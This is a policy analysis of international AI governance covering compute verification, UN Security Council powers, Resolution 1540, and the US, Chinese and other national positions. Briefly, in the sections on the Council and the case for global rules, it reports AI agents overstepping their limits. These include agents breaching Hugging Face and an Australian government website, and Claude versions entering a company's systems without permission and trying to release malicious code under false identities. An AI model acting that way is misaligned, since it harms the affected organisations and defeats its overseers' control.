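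These methods would not catch a few people who ask an existing model for help with a weapon, because that takes very little computing. They could, however, verify that developers follow a rule. Baker and colleagues give the example of requiring developers to test, before large-scale deployment, how far each new frontier model would widen access to weapons of mass destruction. So the ban that governments could most easily accept is hard to verify in its simplest form. The available methods are better suited to a cap on large training runs, which governments would resist much more.

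The table summarises five kinds of method. Its readiness ratings draw mainly on Ansari's review of the published evidence on 20 hardware mechanisms and, for whistleblowers, on Baker and colleagues.

| Method | What it can detect | What a rival may learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and data-centre accounting | Missing chips and large undeclared data centres | How much computing power a country has, and where | Trade data and power monitoring are usable now; a chip registry needs some engineering |
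| On-site inspection | Undeclared chips, broken seals, altered meters | The layout, equipment and security of a site | Usable now |
| Records of training runs | False claims about a declared run, unexplained chip time | Code, data and model parameters, unless strong protections work | Needs research and development |
| Tests by a trusted third party | Dangerous abilities in a declared model | How the model behaves, and its parameters if security fails | Usable now with a willing company; not yet secure against a hostile state |
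| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and false declarations of any kind | Whatever the informant tells | Usable now, with uncertain results |

### Counting chips and looking for data centres

A few companies control the supply of advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the advanced processors, ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and three firms make the memory. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory think inspectors could therefore follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Their paper considers only whether this is technically possible, not the legal and political obstacles, which may be larger.

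Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch could identify the owners of 15.7 million, but the large data centres it had identified from public sources held only 15% of the total. An inspectorate with access to sales records would find more, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for.

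Satellites can find some hidden data centres. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling plant looks too large for the building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or a hotel, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all the smaller ones, though the sample included only four of these. They also warn that a state that tried to conceal its chips might hide 10,000 to 100,000 of them. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than those found in public research.

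Whether a hidden site of 10,000 chips matters depends on the agreement's limit. The draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is realistic for an H100 in training, the hidden site would pass the lowest limit in three days and 10²⁵ in about a month, but would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷. A higher limit is therefore much easier to police, but it permits more powerful models. As algorithms improve, developers need less computing to reach the same ability, so governments have to keep lowering the limit, which makes it harder to police.

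Research on those algorithms is harder still to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting frontier development, considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. But researchers need larger experiments to find out which ideas work at scale, and those are easier to notice.

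Developers can also spread a training run over many sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether this method can keep up with the most advanced models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that inspectors should concentrate on tracking chips rather than searching for secret buildings. One way to track chips is to have each one answer coded messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is near the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a software version of this check would cost less than a million dollars over several years. But a state that extracts a chip's secret key can make another device answer in its place.

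### Inspections and records of training runs

Inspectors who visit a data centre can count the chips, compare the total with the owner's declaration and check that cameras and seals are intact. They need to examine only a sample of the chips. If somebody had altered the meters on 1% of them, a random check of 300 would find at least one altered meter about 95% of the time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes that inspectors check only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the monitoring equipment. Such inspections would reveal little about a company's models.

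It would also leave inspectors unaware of what the chips had been doing. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that a forbidden training run leaves nothing behind for a visitor to find. One remedy is to keep inspectors on site permanently, and Scher recommends full-time auditors inside the companies most able to break an agreement. American nuclear power plants have had resident inspectors since 1978. Another remedy is to allow surprise visits. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, but none has ever done so. Governments may not use such a right if they fear the quarrel that would follow.

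Records of training runs would show what the chips had done. During training, the developer saves the model's parameters at intervals and sends the verifier a fingerprint of each copy, a short code that would change if anyone altered the copy. Afterwards the verifier chooses two copies, repeats the training from the earlier one and checks whether the result matches the later one. A developer who lied about the data or the amount of training would risk being caught whichever copies the verifier chose.

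The verifier also has to check that the declared runs account for all the work. Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips, which can provide 7.2 million chip-hours over 30 days. If the verifier can confirm declared jobs worth 6.5 million, 700,000 remain unexplained, about as many as 1,000 chips provide in 29 days. The owner would have to show that the chips were idle during those hours or that the hours were too few to break the rules.

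Repeating part of a training run requires the code, the data and the parameters, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing it on a cluster of chips that both countries trust not to leak anything, which they call "a tall order". Researchers are therefore looking for evidence that reveals less. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200, aiming to check whether the chip is doing the work its owner has declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of everything that passes between a data centre's clusters and the outside world.

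These methods have to work against an owner who is trying to defeat them. Ansari reports that classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in cloud data centres, but nobody has tested them systematically on operators who disguise their work. More secure monitoring would need changes to the chips. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop such chips, and another four years before enough are in use. Amodei told the Council that, if progress continues, AI could match "a country of geniuses in a data center" in one or two years, according to Stanciuc. If he is even roughly right, countries will have to verify the first agreements without these chips.

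Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful than this timetable suggests. They think governments could verify many agreements soon if they allowed enough access, because inspectors on site can often do the job of devices that don't exist yet. This is plausible, but countries would have to reveal the most to each other at the start, when they trust each other least.

### Tests by outsiders and reports by insiders

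A third party could test a model's abilities with the capability evaluations that Altman and Amodei want to standardise. Rival states would also need to make sure that the tested model is the one in use, because a government could submit a harmless version and deploy another. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test in a sealed part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, then checking that the model's fingerprint matches that of the deployed version. They doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. Both sides would also risk exposing secrets, since even the questions in a biological weapons test could reveal to an opponent what the testers consider dangerous.

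Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators of the kind he proposed in his September essay. Such evaluators can make an American company's promises more believable to other American companies. The Chinese government has much less reason to rely on them, since the company chose to let them in and they are subject to American law. An international agreement would need evaluators from both sides or from countries that both trust.

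Whistleblowers need no new technology and can report things that no sensor would find, such as an order to falsify records. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He suggests asylum for people who report on their own governments, and for their families. A government might call such reporting espionage, so a treaty would have to protect whistleblowers and limit what they may disclose. Baker and colleagues would add interviews with staff, as well as ordinary intelligence work, which states already do without permission.

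How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know about a project and how loyal they are. To use invented figures again, if each person on a secret project had a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 200 people would have about a 63% chance of being reported that year, while one with 20 people would have a chance of under 10%. Scher expects AI systems to do much of the work of AI research in future. Secret projects would then need fewer people, and governments would lose much of the value of whistleblowing, one of the few methods they could use immediately.

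### What nuclear inspectors can measure

Altman's 2023 proposal for an AI authority was modeled on the IAEA, and much of the research also takes the agency as its model. Under the IAEA's system, a state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration by counting and measuring. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras, and they can ask for a special inspection if they think they have too little information, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains. They also take samples from the surroundings, which can show traces of undeclared nuclear work. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, the agency uses more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors.

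Like the centrifuges that enrich uranium, AI chips are expensive, few companies can make them, and inspectors can count them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) therefore matches parts of the nuclear system with counterparts for AI, such as tracking critical components and auditing data centres. But chips give off no radiation, so border guards have no detector for them. The same chips can also switch from running a chatbot to running a forbidden training job within a day.

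A trained model is even less like uranium, because a thief can copy it and leave the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Inspectors also cannot measure how dangerous a model is the way they measure uranium enrichment. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that they can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but that "AI capabilities have no equivalent." The closest substitute is testing the model, but experts can disagree about what the results mean. Attempts to read a model's inner workings also do not yet produce evidence that all specialists would accept, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

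The comparison therefore works much better for rules about computing power than for rules about what a model can do. Mauricio Baker argued in an earlier study, which Ansari quotes, that preparation could make the problems of verifying AI treaties no worse than those nuclear arms control has managed before. That seems reasonable for chips, but a ban on AI-made biological weapons is mostly a rule about abilities and intentions, and the nuclear system offers less help with those.

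Nuclear inspectors have also failed. Before the Gulf War of 1991 they regularly visited the sites that Iraq had declared, but missed its secret weapons programme. Governments later gave the agency wider powers to look for undeclared work. Finding hidden data centres is a similar problem, though the buildings are smaller. Belfield points out that countries also took a long time to agree on inspections. The agency's model inspection agreement dates from the early 1970s, thirteen years after the agency was founded.

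States accepted these inspections as part of a bargain. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. An AI agreement would also have to offer something in return, and Amodei's plan offers China little.

### If China does not slow down

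Amodei calls the possibility that China will not slow down the "toughest dilemma". He explained the problem in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. If the United States had a two-year lead, he said, it could spend six months making its own models safe and still be ahead. He saw no good options if the two countries were level.

Amodei's solution is to protect the lead with the export controls he proposed in September. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington to crack down on Chinese use of data centres abroad. In November he still wanted the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

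Export controls help verification in one way, because a country with fewer chips has fewer to hide, but they also make an agreement less attractive to that country. In the example above, suppose that restraint would keep China permanently behind and so is worth only 2 to China instead of 3. Cheating is then worthwhile unless the chance of detection is at least two thirds, twice as high as before. A plan that keeps China behind therefore needs better inspections than one that treats both sides equally, and China would have less reason to let the inspectors in.

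Baker and colleagues describe an alternative to banning chip sales to whole countries. If the United States could verify how a buyer uses its chips, it could sell more of them under supervision. That would be closer to the nuclear bargain, in which countries accept inspections in exchange for the technology. China might still refuse chips that Washington could monitor or switch off, and Ansari expects many governments to see remote off switches as an attack on their sovereignty. American officials would worry that Chinese engineers could disable the monitoring, and nobody has tested the equipment well enough to know whether they could.

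Amodei's position on a full pause depends on the same technology. In his November essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". On 7 December, Betz reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026) that Amodei would support a pause in frontier development if it were global, verifiable and included China, but warned against the United States delaying alone. He also doubted that such an agreement could last and preferred broader measures to slow AI, including national regulation and chip controls, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026). These statements are compatible, because he can be willing to accept a pause without expecting one to happen.

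Verifiability is a demanding condition that governments could easily use as a reason to wait. The most secure methods are years away and no method will find every small cluster, so a government that insisted on certainty would never sign. Governments could begin with chip counts, inspections and whistleblower protection, all possible with present technology, if they accepted a good chance of catching a large violation. Inspections would mean allowing Chinese inspectors into American data centres and American inspectors into Chinese ones.

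## What the United Nations has the power to do

The Security Council has the legal power to grant most of what Altman and Amodei asked for. It could order every country to outlaw the use of AI for biological weapons, to report serious AI incidents and even to admit inspectors. Any of its five permanent members can veto such an order.

### What the Council can decide

The United Nations Charter, the treaty that founded the organisation in 1945, gives the Security Council primary responsibility for peace and security. Under Article 25, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, including those they had no vote on. But much of what the Council adopts is only a recommendation. Lawyers look closely at the verbs, because "decides" normally creates an obligation and "calls upon" normally does not.

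The Security Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII of the Charter. Once the Council determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, it can order measures short of force, such as cutting off trade or communications, or authorise military action. Article 2 bars the UN from intervening in matters that are essentially domestic, except through enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Regulating software companies would usually count as a domestic matter, so an AI resolution would probably need Chapter VII.

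Security Council decisions bind states, not companies, so the Council would have to order the United States to make OpenAI report an incident. If the American government refused, the Council could impose sanctions only through another decision, which the United States could also veto.

A substantive decision by the Security Council needs nine of the fifteen votes and no vote against from a permanent member, so even if all five permanent members agree, they need the votes of four of the ten elected members. An abstention does not count as a veto, so a permanent member can let a resolution it dislikes pass without endorsing it. Procedural decisions, such as whether to hold a meeting, also need nine votes, but nobody can veto them. The United States, which opposed global rules on AI, therefore could not have vetoed the September meeting.

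The Charter also limits the veto by requiring a country to abstain when the Council recommends how to peacefully settle a dispute to which that country is a party. If Australia complained to the Council about the OpenAI agent that got into its health statistics, and the Council treated this as a dispute with the United States, the United States could not veto a recommendation about it. However, Council members have rarely applied this rule, and the recommendation would not be binding.

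### Whether frontier AI is a threat to the peace

France's argument that AI spreads dual-use expertise supports action against misuse. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, made a broader case in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle*, published in the French journal Le Grand Continent in October 2026. He wrote that the meeting was a response to that summer's accidents. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, he described several versions of Claude that entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities, although they were not supposed to have internet access. Barrot wrote that France judged the risk grave enough for the Council, and that it would be naive to think governments had heard of every incident.

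Neither accident looks like a traditional threat to the peace, since no state attacked another and nobody died. But the Charter does not define the term, and in September 2014 the Council declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, though nobody had caused it on purpose. An AI system that spreads out of control would be a comparable case. But Ebola had already killed more than 2,500 people, whereas France was mostly concerned about what later AI systems might do. Bengio, however, told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", as quoted in Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

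In practice, the Security Council can declare AI a threat to the peace if nine members vote to do so and no permanent member votes against. Governments are far from agreeing on this. On 31 December 2025 Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, all Council members at the time, issued a joint statement committing them to follow what AI means for the Council's work, but it took no position on how to govern AI. In *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, attributes the caution to disagreement among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI. A new informal group of Council experts on technology, peace and security has since met for the first time, on 18 November 2026, according to UN News.

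### Resolution 1540

The Council usually deals with one conflict or country at a time. But at the start of this century, it twice made general rules for every state. In September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it ordered all states to make financing terrorism a crime. In April 2004, it unanimously adopted resolution 1540, on weapons of mass destruction. The Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan had recently confessed to selling weapons technology abroad, and governments feared that terrorists would buy it next.

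Resolution 1540 bars every state from helping terrorists or other non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws that prohibit such actors from making, acquiring, moving or using these weapons. Finally, states must control sensitive materials and police their borders and exports. *1540 COMPASS Issue 3* (2024) summarises the domestic controls as accounting for the materials, securing them and physically protecting them.

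Part of Amodei's proposed ban is therefore already law. Since 2004, Resolution 1540 has required every state to prohibit terrorists from developing biological weapons, including with the help of an AI model. The resolution does not mention the companies that build the models, but its controls cover technology that people could use to design such weapons, if a country has put that technology on its national control list. A government could arguably add the most dangerous models to its list without a new resolution.

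A committee of all fifteen Council members oversees the resolution with the help of a small group of experts. The Council has extended the committee's mandate to the end of November 2032. The committee collects reports from governments and connects countries that need help with others that offer it. It also keeps a table of measures taken for each country, but the 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices* states that these tables are "not a tool for measuring compliance". The committee has no inspectors and cannot punish anyone.

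According to the 1540 Committee, 185 of the UN's 193 members have reported on what they have done or plan to do to carry out Resolution 1540. *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), reports that 157 have named an official contact.

Enforcement is much less consistent. Only six of the eleven countries in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have passed export control laws, UNODA reports, 22 years after the Council required every state to control exports. Costa Rica was still working on its national action plan in April 2026. The committee describes full implementation as "a long-term task", and it has trouble keeping its own posts filled. In March 2026 the United States, as Council president, had to give the committee's annual briefing because the Council had not yet appointed a chair for the year. Council members also asked for vacancies among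 the experts to be filled, and the UK Government argued in *The United Kingdom reiterates its call for all states to fully implement* that the committee and its experts had to be able to "function properly".

Still, Resolution 1540 placed the same duties on every country at once, which a treaty could not have done because some countries would never have signed it. Although the resolution was binding, many governments lacked the money, trained officials or interest to carry out those duties.

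### Whether an AI version could pass

A resolution modelled on Security Council Resolution 1540 might require every state to make its developers test models that could help bioterrorists, safeguard them, and report serious failures. Each country would write and enforce its own law.

This model would avoid some of the objections that governments raised in September. The United States rejects a new global governance structure for AI, but it was the main sponsor of resolution 1540, which relies on national governments. 尚 and 谭 report that Russia wants each state to decide on its own controls, and under this model each state would do so within limits. The permanent members have also cooperated on resolution 1540 in very bad times. In November 2022, nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council voted unanimously to extend the committee's mandate for ten years, according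 to the UAE Mission to the UN.

Resolution 1540 restricted the permanent members very little, however, because it restrained terrorists and didn't limit the five countries' own nuclear arsenals. An AI version would restrain some of the most valuable companies in the United States and China. The UN's scientific panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Most of the burden of any rule on training frontier models would therefore fall on two governments with vetoes.

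The same concentration would make such a rule easier to carry out. Resolution 1540 depends on all 193 members, because terrorists can look for the country with the weakest controls. A rule on training very large models would cover most of the relevant computing power even if only the United States and China obeyed it. But countries with weak controls would still matter for the use of open-weight models.

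Supporters of a resolution on AI would also have to persuade the Council's elected members. When the Council drafted resolution 1540, several countries outside it, including India, objected that fifteen governments were making law for everybody. A resolution on AI would draw the same objection. According to Stimson Center commentary, developing countries repeatedly told the Council in 2025 that they feared being left behind. Their votes might therefore depend on access to AI or help in building it.

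A narrow resolution against bioterrorism could plausibly pass if the US government wanted it. The current US government would almost certainly veto a resolution that made Altman's condition binding, barring companies from training a model without strong evidence of safety.

The 1540 committee could take a smaller step by writing a voluntary guide to AI models that might help people make weapons. It has just produced its first voluntary guide, on export controls, and in 2027 it will hold a comprehensive review of how states carry out Resolution 1540. Officials and companies already discussed AI as a problem for export controls at a Japanese–Philippine forum on the resolution in March 2026. A guide needs no new resolution, but the committee works by consensus, so any of its fifteen members could block it.

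### The General Assembly, the panel and the Dialogue

Each of the 193 members of the General Assembly has one vote, and none has a veto. The Assembly may discuss anything within the scope of the Charter, but on most subjects it can only make recommendations. It can make binding decisions about the UN's own affairs, such as the budget. In March 2024 it adopted a resolution proposed by the United States on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The resolution passed by consensus but did not oblige any government to change its laws.

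The Assembly can also create new bodies. In August 2025 it used resolution 79/325 to establish the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel published a brief on agents just before the Council met. The details below come mainly from Tanner and colleagues.

| | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Assess the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects | Bring governments and others together to discuss how to govern AI |
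| Members | 40 experts from all five UN regions; Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa are co-chairs | All 193 member states, joined by companies, researchers and civil society |
| Mandate | Three years | Two sessions: Geneva in July 2026 and New York in May 2027 |
| Output by September 2026 | A preliminary report and a brief on AI agents | A two-day session, after consultations that drew over 1,500 written submissions |

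Neither body can require a company to open its models to examination or a government to pass a law. The panel's co-chairs also chose not to recommend policies, because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence, so the licensing that Bengio called for at the Council was not a panel recommendation. This restraint may help the panel keep the trust of governments that disagree about regulation. Its next annual report will inform the New York session.

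The Dialogue gives smaller countries a say that they lack in the Council and in American or Chinese coalitions. Some participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for developing countries to influence global AI governance, while others found the debate abstract. In the written submissions, governments put help with building AI capacity first, whereas most other groups put safety first. Altman and Amodei were therefore asking for safety rules from governments that, as a group, gave capacity building a higher priority.

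Radio Rebelde's *Artificial Intelligence Joins UN Agenda as a Global Governance Priority* quotes Isabella Wilkinson, of the British research institute Chatham House, predicting in September 2025 that the panel and the Dialogue would be "mostly powerless". She has been right so far about binding rules. But the panel has given governments a common description of the July attack, which they would need before they could agree on rules to prevent another. The Dialogue's mandate ends after New York unless the Assembly renews it.

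The UN could help develop Altman's common standards through the International Telecommunication Union, its agency for communications technology. The agency already writes technical standards, and in July it held a workshop on testing and comparing AI models. It could help define a test without deciding who has to take it.

### A treaty with its own agency

At the Council, Barrot compared AI with the atom and said that the international community "must now regulate AI", according to Borenstein and Peltz. The UN's early work on atomic energy is a discouraging precedent. In January 1946 the General Assembly's first resolution set up a commission to propose controls on atomic energy. The United States then offered to hand its atomic weapons to an international authority, on condition that no country could veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto or to accept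 inspections before the Americans disarmed, and the plan failed.

Countries later created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) by separate treaty. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953, and it opened in 1957. It now has about 2,500 staff and a regular budget of more than €400 million a year. Governments that wanted an AI agency could negotiate a treaty in the same way, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the treaty.

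But a treaty binds only the countries that join. This limits China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed to establish in July 2026. No Western country signed, and participants in the discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues saw the launch as being for show, with no clear commitments. An agency without China would have a similar gap, and one without the United States would leave out about three quarters of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers.

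Treaties also take time. The Assembly voted in December 2019 to begin work on a convention against cybercrime, adopted the text five years later and opened it for signature in 2025. The convention takes effect only after forty countries have ratified it.

France has meanwhile pursued a faster but weaker option outside the UN. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration, appeared on 9 November, less than seven weeks after the Council meeting. It cites the meeting among the efforts it builds on and promises a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Declarations can be produced this quickly partly because they create no legal duties.

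### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, are the closest test of how fast UN negotiations can produce rules on AI. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2013 its parties agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, and talks began in Geneva the next year. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of the nearly 130 countries can block a result.

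The delay came despite wide support. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution calling for more talks on the subject, and Guterres had asked governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. About 100 countries pushed in Geneva in November 2026 to negotiate a legally binding instrument but fell short, UN News reports, leaving no binding rules after thirteen years of discussion.

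That pace is far too slow to keep up with AI. A rule that named specific tests or computing limits in 2026 could be obsolete before it took effect, so a treaty would need an agency or a committee with the power to update the details.

Autonomous weapons are also especially hard to regulate, because several of the most powerful armies are building them. The Council took seventeen days to order states to outlaw terrorist financing, and about seven months to adopt resolution 1540 after President Bush requested it. It acted quickly because its permanent members were restraining others. Amodei's proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons could be adopted about as quickly, since states have already renounced the weapons. Limits on how companies train frontier models are closer to the autonomous weapons case, because the United States and China would have to restrain a technology in which each hopes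 to lead.

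## Global rules or national rules: how governments answered

Governments at the Council did not agree that they needed common rules, and until they agree, they have little reason to negotiate over inspectors or legal powers. France and Britain accepted the case for global rules, and the United States rejected it. China wanted the UN to take the lead but also wanted every country to choose its own technology. Russia wanted each state to keep control at home.

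### The argument for global rules

The case for global rules has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The dangers of frontier AI cross borders.
2. No company or country can contain them alone.
3. Competition punishes any company or country that is careful on its own.
4. Governments therefore need common rules.

The first premise comes from Bengio, who spoke of a danger that crosses borders. The plainest statement of the second is Amodei's, quoted by Reuters: "No leader, no company and no nation can manage this alone." The third comes from Amodei's September essay, in which he concluded that one careful company's example was no longer enough.

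President Trump denied that the danger is serious. After Amodei's essay appeared, he called the existential threat a "hoax" and wrote that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president, according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026). Nobody has demonstrated that AI will threaten humanity's existence, so he can fairly ask for more evidence. But the case for common rules does not depend on a risk of extinction. If an AI agent can break into a foreign government's computers, that government has enough reason to want at least a rule about warnings.

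The premise that AI risks cross borders has the best evidence. An American company's agent got into an Australian government website, and people anywhere can download the same open-weight model. But much AI law covers other matters. Reuters notes that China requires companies to label AI-generated content and regulates algorithms and training data, whereas Trump has argued that the United States needs no new AI-specific rules. A worldwide rule on labels or training data would impose one country's politics on the rest for little gain in safety. The premise supports common rules on a few dangers, such as biological weapons and runaway agents, which is roughly what Altman and Amodei asked for.

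How much a country can reduce the dangers alone depends on how many frontier developers it can regulate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies each have a 2% chance per year of causing a serious accident abroad, and that good rules would reduce this to 0.5%. Without rules, the chance of at least one accident in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If all five companies follow the rules, it falls to about 2.5%. If three of the five are American and only the United States regulates, it falls to about 5.4%. The United States acting alone would achieve almost 60% of the possible reduction in risk, while a country with no frontier developer would achieve none. The example treats the accidents as independent and assumes that foreign companies would not speed up while the American ones were being careful.

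Delangue gave the Council another reason to doubt that only governments acting together can contain the dangers. "We were attacked by AI, but more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI," he said. Hugging Face stopped the July attack without any treaty, relying on a Chinese model because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. But the agents had already been on its servers for two days, and a model with few restrictions is just as useful to an attacker.

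Bengio disputed the premise about competition. "The race is not a law of nature," he told the Council, according to Stanciuc, and he blamed it on choices the companies had made. The companies had said they would slow down if they could, and he answered, "They can." Amodei partly conceded the point by promising that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary. Bengio is right that each company is free to stop, but a company that stops alone removes only the risk from its own models, and its rivals may gain the customers and researchers it loses.

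Competition between AI developers is a strong argument for a US law and for a deal with China, but a much weaker one for a treaty among 193 states. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American companies, so a single US law could hold them to the same pace. Only the competition between American and Chinese developers needs an agreement between countries.

Even if all three premises hold, governments could still address the danger without a single set of rules. If every country adopts the same test for dangerous biological skills, they will all miss whatever it misses. Separate national tests might catch those errors, and governments could compare the results. This is a good reason to have several testers, but a weak reason to let each country decide whether to test at all, because a pandemic that started under the weakest rules would reach everyone.

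Countries have also settled disputes over cross-border harm without a global regulator. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington state. Canada and the United States agreed to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let it be used, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another. Canada paid compensation and the smelter had to limit its emissions. Australia could in principle make the same argument about harm from an American AI agent. But the Trail arbitration required both governments' consent, and money could make up for most of the damage. The dispute also took well over a decade, and a state could not wait that long for a ruling on an agent that was still spreading.

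A government with a large market can also impose its rules on foreign companies. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the European Union, wherever it is based. That gives Europe some influence over American and Chinese developers, but only those that want to sell there.

### The United States

Trump presented the American position to the General Assembly on 22 September, the day before the Council met. He called international oversight of AI a "globalist scheme" and said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", Roytburg reports. He added that the people who had warned about global warming "are now saying that AI is going to kill us all."

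Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, gave the Council more of an argument. He said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by the Center on International Cooperation. He said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or set up new global structures, and that the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits. His main reason was that the American people's representatives would make laws for Americans, and that other governments should do the same for their own people, according to *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* by the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı.

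This is a serious argument about democracy, and Altman made part of it himself when he said that decisions about AI must come from governments accountable to their people. It works well for rules that affect only the country that makes them, but Australians had no vote on the rules OpenAI was following when its agent got into their government's website. Even a very strict AI law in Liberia would not change how anyone trains a frontier model.

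American officials had been making similar statements all year. In February, at the AI summit in New Delhi, Kratsios said that AI could not lead to a brighter future if it was subject to "bureaucracies and centralized control", according to Daily Tribune's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report. On 25 June, the deputy secretary of state, Christopher Landau, spoke of dispelling "the myth of AI global governance" in the UN and in China's new AI organisation, according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

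The American position is less absolute than these speeches suggest. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told an audience in June that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but he saw potential benefits in coordinating with other countries on certain national security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). On this view, governments may coordinate as long as no international body governs them. The alert channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September is consistent with this view. Altman's secure channels for sharing information about threats would probably be acceptable too, and so might Amodei's notification system if governments ran it directly. Voluntary common standards would need no new authority, but American officials might well regard standards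 with compliance checks as the drift that Kratsios warned against.

The administration has been less consistent about sovereignty. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, an essay published by the State Department, Helberg (2026) attacked the UN for encouraging every country to own a minimum of AI, with its own computers, data and models, an idea he called "backward and counterproductive". Three months later Kratsios told the Council that countries needed an open and cooperative ecosystem built on sovereign infrastructure and national capacity. The two statements are compatible if a sovereign country may run American technology on its own soil but should not try to build a replacement for it, a reading that would also suit American exporters.

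According to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, Washington twice restricted or delayed frontier models at home within about five weeks in the summer of 2026 because of fears about cyberattacks, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In the post where he called the existential threat a hoax, Trump claimed that his administration already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and singled out Amodei by name.

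None of this contradicts Kratsios, who objected only to international control. It does not strictly contradict Trump either, since a president can dismiss talk of extinction and still worry about hackers. The weakness is that the government makes no new AI rules but intervenes suddenly. Congress has not defined when an agency may hold back a model, so a company cannot predict what will happen to its next release, and a foreign government cannot tell what checks a model passed before it arrived. Although the United States told other countries to govern AI for themselves, it decided which American models they could use and did not publish those judgements.

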